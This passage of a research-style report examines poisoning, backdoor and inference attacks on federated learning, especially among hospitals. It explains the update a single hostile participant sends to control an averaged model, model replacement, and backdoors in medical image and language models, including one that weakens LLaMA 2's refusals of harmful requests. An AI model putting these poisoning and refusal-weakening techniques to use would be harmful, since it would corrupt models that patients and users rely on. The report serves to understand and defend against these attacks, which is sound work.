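S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × d × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary examples that already contain the signal, and d measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly those examples favour some other label. Under the formula, the collective's examples have to outweigh the ordinary ones that contain the signal, which is easy if there are hardly any.

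A small group can succeed by choosing a very rare signal. In the worst case (d = 1), if the signal appears in one in 10,000 ordinary examples, a collective of 0.1% of the population is enough for a 90% success rate. If it appears in one in 100, the collective needs about 9% of the population.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 real résumés, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag them with ten computing skills. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success. Participants who could change the text but not the labels needed a few hundred. The signal's position in the résumé hardly mattered, as long as the signal occurred nowhere else in the collection.

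Keyboard users are in the stronger of these two positions because the next word they type is the label. A group could agree to always type a certain name after a rare phrase. Each phone would still run the genuine app and send a correctly calculated update, so inspecting the phone's software would reveal nothing wrong.

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", since people are using their own data to pursue legitimate interests. Technically, however, the freelancers' strategy is data poisoning that plants a backdoor, and an advertising agency could pay people to do the same. Groups of people have already tried to influence algorithms. The paper mentions social media users who shared screenshots of harmful posts to avoid promoting the originals, and people who created bots to mislead a crowdsourced navigation system. These bots were fake participants, much like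 emulated phones.

A collective need not make the model worse for anyone else. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used a recommendation model released by a large music streaming company and simulated fans who each added a song by a little-known artist at a carefully chosen place in their playlists. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), changing a single playlist had little effect, but enough fans acting together could get the song recommended more often, while recommendations for other users stayed largely the same. An operator that monitors only overall quality would probably not notice.

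Organisers still have to recruit enough people, and the platform may penalise those who take part. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) therefore develops ways for a group to estimate its effect before anyone alters any data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups acting on the same model.

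Differential privacy is meant to protect individuals, but it also makes coordination harder. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment, and added tests on images and bank marketing records, using differential privacy, which caps each example's influence and adds noise. Stronger privacy protection meant that a collective had to be larger to succeed. But the firm could not add enough noise to suppress a sizeable collective without making its own model much less accurate.

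Gboard caps each phone's whole update rather than each example, so one user who types a phrase that a group has agreed on a thousand times cannot have the influence of a thousand users.

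## Why might a hospital work against the operator?

An operator that trains with hospitals knows who they are. Each hospital has a legal department and has signed an agreement, so an attacker cannot invent a hundred hospitals as they could a hundred phones. Managers who sabotaged the shared model would risk their hospital's reputation and usually gain little.

A hospital has duties that come before the shared model. It has to treat patients, keep their records confidential, keep its computers running and stay within its budget, and joining a federation can interfere with all of these. Boutros points out that a hospital may have to run code written by outsiders, make exceptions to its security rules and pay for computing that other institutions request. A hospital that trains on fewer records than it promised, or delays installing new training software, may simply be putting these duties first.

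A hospital's managers don't control everything its training server sends. An intruder, an employee or a software supplier could change an update while the managers believe they are keeping to the agreement.

### Intruders

Criminals often break into health organisations. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 460 ransomware complaints from the health sector in 2025, more than from any other critical sector. Ransomware locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The sector also reported 182 data breaches. In 2024 it had reported fewer than 258 ransomware incidents, according to the American Hospital Association (2025), so its reports of ransomware rose much faster than those from all victims, which rose by 14%.

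American health organisations must also report any breach that affects 500 or more people to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HIPAA Journal (2026) reports that by June 2026 the department's public list had 772 such breaches for 2025, a record. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* lists 663 for 2024. Of those, 534 involved hacking or similar incidents. Hospitals, clinics and other care providers reported 505 of the 663.

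These figures cover much more than hospitals, and they don't show how often intruders gained the administrator rights they would need to replace an update. An intruder can extend such rights quickly, though. Many hospitals manage their accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. HIT Consultant explains that an intruder who takes over one of its central servers can create a new administrator account, which the system then copies across the whole network. If the hospital also manages its training server through Active Directory, the intruder can control that server too.

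PwC's investigation, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), describes a 2021 intrusion of this kind into Ireland's public health service, the HSE. An employee opened a malicious email attachment in March, and over the next eight weeks the attackers took over many accounts with administrative privileges and moved into several hospitals. The antivirus software on the first infected computer detected two of their tools within a fortnight, but it was set only to monitor, so it did not block them. The attackers revealed themselves in May by starting the ransomware.

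More recently, intruders attacked the American dialysis company DaVita. TechTarget reports that the attack began on 24 March 2025, according to DaVita's official notice, and that the company's experts blocked the intruders from its servers on 12 April. The notice does not specify what rights the intruders had. If DaVita had been training a federated model at one round a day, 19 rounds would have taken place in that time.

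The attackers in these cases wanted money. Indiana's cybersecurity council, the IECC, found that the groups that attacked health care in 2025 mainly wanted payment, and that they typically entered with stolen passwords, copied data and threatened to publish it. Ransomware also tends to stop federated training rather than corrupt it. After an attack on 6 April 2026, Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts diverted ambulances, cancelled cancer treatments and switched to paper, according to Security Boulevard's *Brockton Hospital cyberattack keeps downtime procedures in place as recovery continues* (2026). An operator would notice if such a hospital stopped sending updates. The danger to the model is greatest in the weeks before anyone notices the intrusion, when the training server still appears to work normally.

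### Employees and suppliers

An employee who administers the training server already has access, and could alter the model because of a grudge or a bribe, or to hide an earlier mistake. A researcher might also leave out difficult cases to make the hospital's results look better, without meaning any harm to the other members.

Misuse of access by hospital staff is well documented, but the known cases mostly involve curiosity. The HHS Office for Civil Rights received 74,299 reports of smaller breaches for 2024, many of them about employees who had looked up the records of colleagues, friends or relatives. Reading a record is very different from tampering with a model, so we can't use these reports to estimate how likely sabotage is. But they are evidence that hospitals can't rely on employees to use their access only as the rules allow.

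Suppliers can affect many hospitals at once. In 2024, companies that handle patient data for health organisations filed 16% of the reports of large breaches, but those breaches accounted for 85% of the people affected. Most of these people were affected by one ransomware attack on a company that processes medical claims.

Federated learning depends on suppliers in a similar way, because the members of a federation generally install the same training software. If someone slipped malicious code into a new version, every hospital that installed it could send poisoned updates, and the operator would have no honest majority to compare them with. The hospitals' administrators could all truthfully confirm that they were running the approved version.

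### Free riding

A hospital can also take the shared model while contributing little or nothing to it, which is called free riding. Suppose four hospitals build a model together. Taking part honestly costs each of them $50,000 for labelling and computing, and each hospital's data makes the finished model worth $30,000 more to every member. One hospital's gain, in thousands of dollars, is then:

| | The other three contribute | The other three free-ride |
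|---|---|---|
| It contributes | 4 × 30 − 50 = 70 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| It free-rides | 3 × 30 = 90 | 0 |

The hospital is $20,000 better off if it free-rides, whatever the other three do. But if all four free-ride, each gains nothing instead of $70,000.

A hospital has more reason to participate honestly when its own data matters more to it than the other members' data does. If its patients are unusual and its records make the model worth $60,000 more to it, honest participation brings in 3 × 30 + 60 − 50 = 100 (in thousands of dollars), against 90 for free riding. The hospital gets this benefit only if the finished model performs well on those patients. Boutros recommends checking for hospitals that contribute rare cases but get poor results locally. Such hospitals would have good reason to put in less effort.

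The simplest way to free-ride is to send back the model unchanged, so that Δ_i = 0. If the hospital has a quarter of the weight, the shared model moves three quarters as far in that round as it would without that hospital. This slows training but does not push the model in a harmful direction. An operator that can see individual updates can easily detect it.

A more careful free rider can send

Δ_i = G_(t−1) − G_(t−2)

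which is the change that the whole federation made to the model in the previous round. A hospital that takes part in every round has both models, so it can calculate this without using a single patient record. The result looks like a plausible update because it is made of real ones.

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) studies this trick and proposes a way to detect it. The detector is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct updates, and it flags those that do not fit the usual pattern. It also receives the standard deviation of each update, which measures how widely the update's entries are spread. An average of several hospitals' updates usually has a smaller spread than one hospital's own update, because some of the differences cancel out. The paper also studies free riders that add random noise to hide this.

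This kind of detector only works if the operator sees each hospital's update. It would also have trouble catching a hospital that trains properly on 500 records but reports 5,000 to get more weight, since the update itself would be genuine.

Free riding is dishonest, but the free rider wants the model to be good and is only hoping that others will pay for it.

### Rivalry

A competitor may want the model to be worse. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a company could gain an advantage by slightly reducing the accuracy of a rival's service. In the paper's example, a model for recognising handwritten characters reaches 85% accuracy without an attack and 78% to 82% with one. The operator might never notice, because it has no way of knowing that 85% was possible.

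Hospitals compete for patients, staff and research grants, and some have a commercial interest in their own diagnostic software. But a hospital that sabotaged a federation would also receive the damaged model, so sabotage makes sense only if the hospital has a better model to use or sell. Withholding its best data is a much safer way to protect an advantage. Boutros mentions competitiveness among the reasons institutions don't share data, and advises federations to settle in advance who will own the intellectual property in the model.

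### Mistakes that have the same effect

Honest mistakes can do the same damage as an attack. One hospital may record blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and another in millimoles per litre, which gives numbers about 18 times smaller, so a normal reading of 99 in the first unit is 5.5 in the second. If nobody converts the units, the second hospital's healthy patients will appear to have fatally low blood sugar, and its training server will correctly calculate an update from the misread values.

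A hospital may also mislabel its data by accident. In one attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested, the attacker replaces each label y with C − 1 − y, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, this swaps 0 and 1. A hospital that codes a benign tumour as 1 when everyone else codes it as 0 makes the same swap, and its update will be identical to the attacker's.

Institutions sometimes mean different things by the same label, even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Federated learning*, Horst, Loustalot and colleagues (2025) describe how the Swiss, American and Danish medicines regulators trialled a model that assesses reports of medical device incidents. Horst and colleagues warn that one agency may want to predict how badly a patient was harmed and another how likely the incident is to happen again. If both call their target "risk", the shared model will learn a mixture of the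 two.

Boutros calls systematic differences between sites "batch effects" and notes that their effects can resemble those of poisoning. Boutros suggests watching for drops in the model's performance and tracing them to the hospital whose data may have caused them. This can identify the hospital but doesn't show whether it intended harm.

### Who is responsible for the records, and who may see them

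The operator is usually not allowed to settle such a question by looking at the patient records behind the update, because data-protection law requires a separate justification for access to records.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the main responsibility on the "controller", whoever decides why and how personal data is used. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, explains that a hospital is normally a controller of its patients' records, or a joint controller if it makes these decisions with others. The operator may be a controller, a joint controller or a "processor" that acts on somebody else's instructions, depending on who actually makes the decisions. Keeping the records inside the hospital does not determine these roles.

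As a joint controller, the operator has duties but no general right to read the records. Horst and colleagues point out that each participant needs its own legal basis for using personal data, and the GDPR limits that use to what its purpose requires. An operator that chose federated learning to avoid needing the records will find it hard to argue later that it needs them.

Hospitals could replace names with codes. The EU's highest court has ruled that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the people in it. But Jacquemin advises caution with health data, because detailed records can identify a patient even without a name, especially one with a rare disease.

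Even the updates may be personal data. *Linking health data with trust* (2026), from the EU-funded heart-disease project CVDLINK, states that updates "carry no personal information". Jacquemin cites a legal review that concluded the opposite about many updates from individual institutions. The cautious view seems better founded, since researchers have recovered traces of training data from such updates. Consent is only one of several possible legal grounds for using health data under the GDPR, although CVDLINK says that explicit consent is required.

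The main US law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), forbids hospitals to use or disclose identifiable patient records except as its rules permit. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, any other access counts as a breach unless the hospital can show that the data's privacy or security was probably not harmed. A hospital that opened its records to the operator without permission could therefore have to notify every affected patient within 60 days.

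HIPAA does allow an operator to see a hospital's records in some cases. A hospital may share records with a company that works on its behalf under a suitable contract, and researchers can obtain patients' authorisation or a waiver from an ethics board. The law also does not cover properly de-identified records, which the Cancer AI Alliance uses. An operator that wants to inspect records should arrange access before training starts, although some hospitals might then refuse to join.

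The European Health Data Space is a newer EU law meant to make health data easier to use across borders, including for research. It came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on research will not apply until March 2029. Researchers will apply to a public body for a permit and work with the data in a secure environment, from which they may take only anonymous results. The hospital remains responsible for handing over the data, and the permit holder becomes responsible for how it uses that data.

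Jacquemin reports that the Health Data Space is also testing federated methods. An operator with a suitable permit might be able to examine coded records in the secure environment. But a permit covers a project described in advance, so it would be little help if a strange update arrived halfway through training.

In practice, the operator has to ask the hospital to check its own records. The operator can request summaries, such as the number of patients with each diagnosis or the range of each measurement, which would immediately show a mix-up of units. This works well when the hospital is honest and competent, but someone who has taken over its systems may be able to falsify the summaries too.

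### Do contracts make update poisoning unlikely?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that update poisoning is not a practical threat among institutions. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs federated systems, though mainly on phones. They reason that an attacker has to keep control of a participant's software for a long time, and that institutions are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. They conclude that an attack would require either several institutions to break their contracts together or one of them to hack the others, which is a crime. In their view, large data breaches are not evidence against this, because breaches are short-lived and only let attackers steal information, not change anything.

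Their experiments supported this conclusion only for data poisoning. They simulated 50 institutions and had a small share of these institutions' users supply data with false labels. The attack had no effect, even with plain averaging and all the poisoned data concentrated in a few institutions, because the many honest institutions outweighed those few. They did not test update poisoning among institutions because they had already ruled it out as impractical. Their result may not apply to a small federation such as the Cancer AI Alliance, in which three honest members would have to outweigh the fourth.

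Contracts give a hospital good reason not to cheat, because the operator knows who it is, can hold it liable and can exclude it. But a hostile hospital with even a tenth of the weight in a plain average could affect the result on its own.

The claim about professional maintenance is weaker. In investigations in 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights found health organisations that never reviewed their system activity records, and others that did so only after something had gone wrong. Many added a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, only after a breach. Organisations under investigation are probably worse than average, but these were still professional institutions with legal obligations to protect their data.

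The claim about breaches does not hold for ransomware. An attacker who can encrypt a hospital's servers can also change them, and the intruders at the HSE had eight weeks to do so. Whether eight weeks is enough depends on when the federation trains, but it is not a short time for a project that runs one or more rounds a day.

A better reason to expect few attacks is the lack of a motive. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that somebody skilled enough to hijack phones for update poisoning could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. This applies at least as well to hospitals, where criminals already collect ransoms. It does not apply to an attacker who cares about the model itself, such as a competitor or a hostile government.

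Their conclusion may therefore be right for most hospitals today, but contracts and good maintenance are not the main reasons. A federation agreement can do more about some of the routes to harm than about others:

| Route | Does someone mean to harm the model? | Do the hospital's managers know? | What the agreement can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Only if the intruder targets the model | Often not for weeks | Set security standards; require a report once the hospital finds out |
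| Employee | Sometimes | Usually not | Restrict access, allow audits |
| Compromised supplier | Only if the attacker targets the model | No | Limit which software members may install |
| Free riding | No, but it is dishonest | Usually | Define a fair contribution; withhold the model |
| Rivalry | Yes, if it leads to sabotage | Usually | Impose penalties; exclude the hospital |
| Mistakes in units, labels or coding | No | No | Fix common definitions; require corrections |

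Boutros recommends a written agreement that settles each member's role under data-protection law, how members report incidents, and what happens when a member leaves. The agreement should also include a plan for responding to poisoning, with a way to restore an earlier version of the model and a way to remove a member's influence from the model.

Under its agreement with the hospital, the operator deals with a known institution that it can hold liable and, if the agreement says so, audit. An intruder in the hospital's systems has not signed the agreement and doesn't care if the hospital loses its place in the federation. The hospital also can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. An audit might find the intruder, but only if the hospital kept reliable activity records and the intruder did not alter them.

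Excluding the hospital after an intrusion stops further updates from it but leaves the earlier ones in the model. To undo them, the operator can go back to a version from before the intrusion and retrain from there, but this also discards everything the other hospitals have contributed since. The operator therefore needs to know when the intrusion began, which can be well before it is stopped. In DaVita's case, the company's notice gives a starting date 19 days before it shut the attackers out.

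## What can one hostile participant do?

Suppose ten hospitals whose updates count equally are training a model, and an intruder controls one hospital's training server. For one of the model's parameters, the nine honest hospitals each send an update of +1, and the intruder sends −19. The average update is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so the parameter moves as far as the honest hospitals intended, but in the opposite direction.

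The intruder could have set the average to any other value. Sending +491, for example, would have made it +50. The same calculation works for every parameter, so one hospital can determine the entire next shared model.

### Why no weighted average is safe

Giving the hospitals different weights doesn't solve the problem. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear combination of updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant. A linear combination multiplies each update by a fixed number and adds up the results, as federated averaging does.

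The proof is short. Let w_i be the weight of participant i, with no weight equal to zero, and let U be the result that a hostile participant h wants. It sends

Δ_h = (U − Σ_(i≠h) w_i Δ_i) / w_h

where the sum covers everyone else. The server multiplies this update by w_h, which gives U minus the others' contributions. It then adds the others' contributions, which cancel out and leave U. In the example, U is −1 and the honest hospitals contribute 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the intruder sends (−1 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −19.

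If the server cut the intruder's weight to 0.05 and divided the rest equally among the other nine, the intruder would only have to send −39. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server would first need to know which participant is hostile.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows what everyone else is sending. A hostile hospital usually doesn't, but it can estimate it. If it expects honest updates of +1 and they turn out to be +1.2, sending −19 gives an average of −0.82 instead of the intended −1. Estimating gets easier late in training. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observe that the honest updates then largely cancel out, so an attacker can treat their sum as roughly zero.

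A phone with 1/6,500 of the weight in the average would have to send an update about 6,500 times as large as the change it wants. Gboard caps the length of updates, but someone who controls the phone's software could remove the cap. An operator can also replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, and the proof does not apply to such rules.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

The intruder might not be able to send −19 by poisoning data alone, because no data would make the genuine training software produce certain updates.

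Consider a model that sorts images into classes. Each class has a parameter called a bias, which raises or lowers that class's score on every image. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, give the gradient for this kind of parameter, which in slightly different notation is

g_c = (1/m) Σ (p_jc − y_jc)

Here m is the number of images in a batch, and the sum runs over all of them. The model currently gives image j a probability p_jc of belonging to class c, and y_jc is 1 if the image is labeled c and 0 otherwise. Every term in the sum lies between −1 and 1, so the average does too.

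In plain gradient descent, one training step changes the parameter by g_c times the learning rate, which the operator sets. If the learning rate is 0.1, no set of images can move the parameter by more than 0.1 in one step, whatever their labels. More steps can move it further, but the steps become small once the model has learned the false labels, because p_jc is then close to y_jc.

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested how much an attacker can do by poisoning data alone. Ten participants trained the last layer of a model that recognises ten kinds of sketch, and the hostile ones tried to plant a backdoor. Backdoors are usually measured by their success rate, the share of test inputs containing the attacker's chosen feature that get the attacker's chosen answer. The rate was 21.9% with three hostile participants, 31.3% with five, and only 54.7% even when all ten were hostile. The attack's strength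 depended on how much poisoned data went into the average, which the number of hostile participants predicted poorly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared the two kinds of poisoning. They trained a next-word model on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users and treated each user as a participant. To reach a 50% success rate, update poisoning needed 8 hostile participants. Data poisoning needed 400 according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% of participants (about 2,000) according to its results section. By either count, data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many participants.

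### Backdoors and accuracy tests

Accuracy tests that expose an untargeted attack can easily miss a backdoor. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker wanted an image model to label green cars as birds. The standard image collection has at least 50,000 images, and only 30 of them show green cars. If the model got all 30 wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.06 percentage points, too little to notice. An attacker can also choose a feature that no test image contains.

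In model replacement, the attacker trains X, a copy of the current shared model, on ordinary examples mixed with backdoor examples, so that X still does its normal job. The attacker then enlarges the difference between X and the shared model, as fake participants can do with a useless model, and sends the result. If the honest updates roughly cancel out, the next shared model will be close to X.

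The image experiment had 100 participants, and the server picked ten in each round. One attacker, picked for a single round, immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The same attacker could not plant the backdoor in one round by poisoning data. In the Reddit experiment, the attacker made the model complete a particular sentence with a brand name.

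These backdoors faded as honest participants kept training the model, but one of the weaker ones in the Reddit experiment still worked more than 20 rounds later. Backdoors tied to unusual sentences lasted longer, probably because honest users' posts rarely contained anything that would overwrite them. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish, and describes model replacement as less realistic than repeated, smaller contributions.

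Users benefit from a backdoor fading only if the operator releases a version of the model made after the backdoor is gone. A hostile hospital that takes part in every round can keep renewing its backdoor until the release.

### Backdoors in medical image models

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on a medical model trained by five participants. They started from CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, and kept its image-processing part fixed while training only the classifier on top for 50 rounds. Each participant had mostly images of one class, to imitate the differences between hospitals.

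The researchers used three public image collections: colon tissue under a microscope, organs in CT scans, and kidney cells. Their threat model has one compromised participant, which would be a fifth of the federation, but their description of the backdoor experiment does not include the share of participants that were hostile. They tried three attack strengths and found that strength made no difference under plain averaging.

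| Images | Way of combining updates | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy on ordinary images after the attack | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | Plain averaging | 84.74% | 18.69% | 99.93% |
| CT organs | Plain averaging | 90.12% | 33.24% | 70.78% |
| Kidney cells | Plain averaging | 58.96% | 32.07% | 100% |
| Kidney cells | FedProx | 45.99% | 43.48–44.96% | 99.84–99.98% |
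| Kidney cells | FedBN | 41.70% | 41.15–41.93% | 96.96–99.65% |

Under plain averaging, the attacks had success rates of 99.93% and 100%, but they were not hidden. Accuracy on colon tissue fell by 66 percentage points, so the simplest test would have exposed the attack. The models may not have learned to recognise the attacker's feature. A model that gives the attacker's answer for every image also has a success rate of 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary images equals the share that belong to the attacker's class. Two training methods ended at exactly 32.07% accuracy on the kidney cells, as we would expect if both models were doing this.

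The attacks in the last two rows are more worrying because an accuracy test would not have caught them. FedProx discourages participants' models from moving far from the shared one, and FedBN lets each participant keep some of its model's layers to itself. With both methods, the backdoor worked almost every time on kidney cells, while ordinary accuracy stayed within about three points of its original level. However, a model that is right less than half the time is unlikely to reach patients.

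Other combinations were safer. On colon tissue, FedProx kept its accuracy and the backdoor worked about half the time. With FedPer, which gives each participant its own classifier, the success rate ranged from 0% on CT scans to 100% on kidney cells. A backdoor can therefore work in a federated medical model, but these results vary too much to give a typical success rate for one hostile hospital.

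### Backdoors in language models

Organisations that use federated learning for a large language model usually fine-tune a finished model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on their own material, and they often train only a small set of added parameters.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with ten participants over 20 rounds, testing five kinds of backdoor and varying the number of hostile participants. Under plain averaging, a lone attacker succeeded about 10% of the time on average. Three of the five backdoors failed completely, and the best one worked 37% of the time. The average rose to 16% with two attackers and 38% with three. In the main experiments, with up to four attackers, backdoors that made Meta's LLaMA 2 give insulting answers worked 44% to 92% of the time.

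This doesn't contradict Blanchard and colleagues' proof. The attackers in these experiments enlarged their updates only slightly, so each had little more than its one-tenth share of influence over the average. A lone attacker could have enlarged its update much more, though that might have made it conspicuous.

The fine-tuned models also predicted text poorly. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and picking words at random gives a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary. Under plain averaging, perplexity was above 255,000, which is larger than the vocabulary of any of the three models tested. The experiments therefore show that a backdoor can survive averaging, but not that it can go unnoticed in a model that otherwise works well.

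Some of the attacks were meant to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. After these attacks, LLaMA 2 complied 43% to 57% of the time when the attacker's trigger was present and 40% to 47% when it was absent. With Chen and colleagues' own defence in place, it complied at most 1% of the time without the trigger. The attack had therefore weakened the model's refusals in general, which an operator could discover by testing the model with harmful requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) had already described an attack with this aim, in which hostile participants follow the normal training procedure but use examples of unsafe behaviour.

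An attacker may not need to join the federation. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied participants that are all honest but have unknowingly collected poisoned text, for example from a public dataset. They fine-tuned two language models to answer questions, again with ten participants, and poisoned 10% of some participants' examples. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one participant had poisoned data, and more than 60% of the time when four did.

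Spreading the poisoned examples across all participants was more effective. When 2% of every participant's examples were poisoned, the success rate exceeded 70%, and at 6% it levelled off near 95%. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly. One person who plants text in a source that every participant uses can therefore do much more harm than one participant who poisons only its own data. However, the experiment gave all participants similar data, and real organisations may have fewer sources in common.

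Clean data from honest participants may not dilute the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data during ordinary, non-federated training can make a backdoor stronger in small models. In one test, they trained an image classifier with 500 handwritten digits that carried a mark and had the wrong label. When the mark appeared on other digits, the classifier gave the attacker's answer 9.8% of the time. This rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the mark.

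In a test with a language model, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone, but the backdoor worked 72% of the time once the researchers had added 100,000 clean ones. According to the researchers, a model trained only on poisoned examples cannot learn whether the strange answer goes with the task or with the mark that triggers the backdoor. They say it can learn this from clean examples of the same task without the mark. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect.

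Clarke and colleagues trained each model on all the examples together rather than by federated learning, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, honest hospitals working on the same task would supply the kind of clean data that strengthens a backdoor.

### What a participant can learn

A participant can also attack without changing anything, by studying the shared model it receives. Secure aggregation doesn't hide this model from participants, because it protects only the updates they send. A hospital that leaves the federation can keep its last copy of the model. A contract can forbid the hospital to use or sell that copy, but can't ensure that the copy is deleted.

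A copy of the model also makes evasion easier, because an attacker can use the parameters to calculate which tiny changes to an image will most disturb its answer. Fime and colleagues tested this on their models that had no backdoor. One of their weakest attacks made changes too small to see, yet under plain averaging it reduced accuracy from 90% to 77% on CT scans, from 85% to 38% on colon tissue, and from 59% to 4% on kidney cells.

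The shared models also contain information about other participants. From G_(t−1), G_t and its own update, a hospital can calculate

Σ_(i≠h) w_i Δ_i = G_t − G_(t−1) − w_h Δ_h

which is the others' combined contribution. In a federation of two, this reveals the other hospital's weighted update exactly. In a federation of four, the hospital gets the sum of three updates and cannot directly separate them. Secure aggregation makes no difference here either, since the calculation uses only the shared models and the hospital's own update. The noise added for differential privacy does obscure the result.

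Combining updates hides much of the information about participants' data. Perifanis and Pavlidis tried to work out how many examples of each class the participants had used, mainly from the change in the shared model over one round. They worked from the server's position, but participants see the same change. They recovered 87.5% of the counts with one participant and 75% with five or ten. Guessing that all classes were equally common would have recovered 80%.

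A language model may reveal more, because it can repeat pieces of its training text. *Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one participant could extract personal details from another's documents. Five participants fine-tuned models on Chinese legal texts. The attacker followed the training procedure correctly. It then took the words that came before names, addresses and birthdays in its own documents and had the shared model continue them. The victim had 8,870 personal details that did not appear in the attacker's data. With about 71,000 prompts, the attacker obtained 20% to 31% of those details, depending on the model. With three million prompts, each used 15 times, it obtained up to 56.6%.

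Those figures greatly overstate what leaked through fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues repeated the attack on the original models, before any participant had fine-tuned them, and obtained most of the same details. In one comparison, 1,801 details came from both versions of the model, 682 only from the fine-tuned version and 518 only from the original. In another, 407 came only from the fine-tuned version and 405 only from the original. The original models' training data probably already included many of these public court documents, and some names and dates may have been lucky guesses.

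The researchers also replaced the personal details they had labelled in the training data with asterisks, but the share the attacker extracted fell only from 22.93% to 22.74%. It should have fallen much more if fine-tuning had been the main source of the details. However, the researchers also extracted 23% and 26% from two other models whose original training had not included Chinese legal documents. Earlier exposure to the documents is therefore an unlikely explanation for those two models, but guessing is still possible.

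Some details probably leaked from one participant to another, although far fewer than 56.6%. An operator would see no sign of such an attack, because the participant sends correct updates and queries the model on its own computer.

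## Why can the operator not simply inspect the updates?

An operator that looked at each of the ten hospitals' updates would notice the −19 immediately, but the hospitals have good reason not to show their updates. A hospital calculates its update from patients' records, and someone who has both the update and the model it started from can sometimes reconstruct those records. The operator already can't be sure that participants send honest updates, and they can't be sure that it will only average what they send.

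### Working back from an update to the data

Consider a very small model that predicts a patient's risk score, p. It multiplies each measurement x_k by a parameter w_k, adds up the results and adds one more parameter, b:

p = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + b

Suppose a model predicts a patient's score as p = Σ w_k x_k + b, where the x_k are the patient's measurements. A hospital takes one training step on a single patient whose true score is y, using ½(p − y)² as the error. The gradient then has an entry (p − y)x_k for each weight w_k and an entry p − y for b. Dividing the entry for w_k by the entry for b gives the patient's measurement x_k.

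If the patient is 70 years old with a blood pressure of 150, and the prediction is 0.2 too high, the entries are 14 for age, 30 for blood pressure and 0.2 for b. The operator divides 14 and 30 by 0.2 and gets 70 and 150. The hospital sends the gradient multiplied by a constant, but the constant cancels out in the division. The same division recovers the input to a neural network if the network's first layer has this form.

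The calculation fails when there is a second patient. If that patient is 40 and the prediction is 0.3 too high, the entries for age add up to 14 + 12 = 26 and the entries for b add up to 0.5. Dividing 26 by 0.5 gives 52, which is neither patient's age.

For larger networks, an attacker can instead search for the data, a method called gradient inversion. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced it in 2019, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). The attacker starts with a random image, calculates the gradient it would produce, and compares this with the gradient the participant sent. They then change the image slightly to bring the two gradients closer, and repeat the process thousands of times. The original attack worked on small, simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues recovered larger images from deeper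 networks, partly by favouring images with little speckle. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes later attacks that recovered images from larger batches, combined information from several rounds, or extracted text from language models.

### Reconstruction under realistic conditions

Valadi and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on the image models people use now. Their main tests favoured the attacker, since the participant trained on one image for one step and the attacker already knew its label. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T leaked any recognisable structure. When the participant trained on two images, the reconstruction from Swin-T was almost pure noise. Three models that locate objects in photographs leaked nothing useful when trained in the normal way. The researchers attribute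 this to many different images producing nearly the same gradient in a large network, which leaves the search without a clear target.

An older network, ResNet-18, did leak recognisable images, even from batches of 16 small pictures. In normal training, only a variant that performs some operations in a different order leaked them. The standard version leaked images only when participants trained it in the mode meant for running a finished model. Valadi and colleagues warn that medical-imaging projects often use small networks and low-resolution images that resemble the vulnerable cases, which their reassuring conclusion doesn't cover. They also left out attackers who have trained their own image model on similar pictures, and they tested only one target image per setting. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a company that makes federated-learning software.

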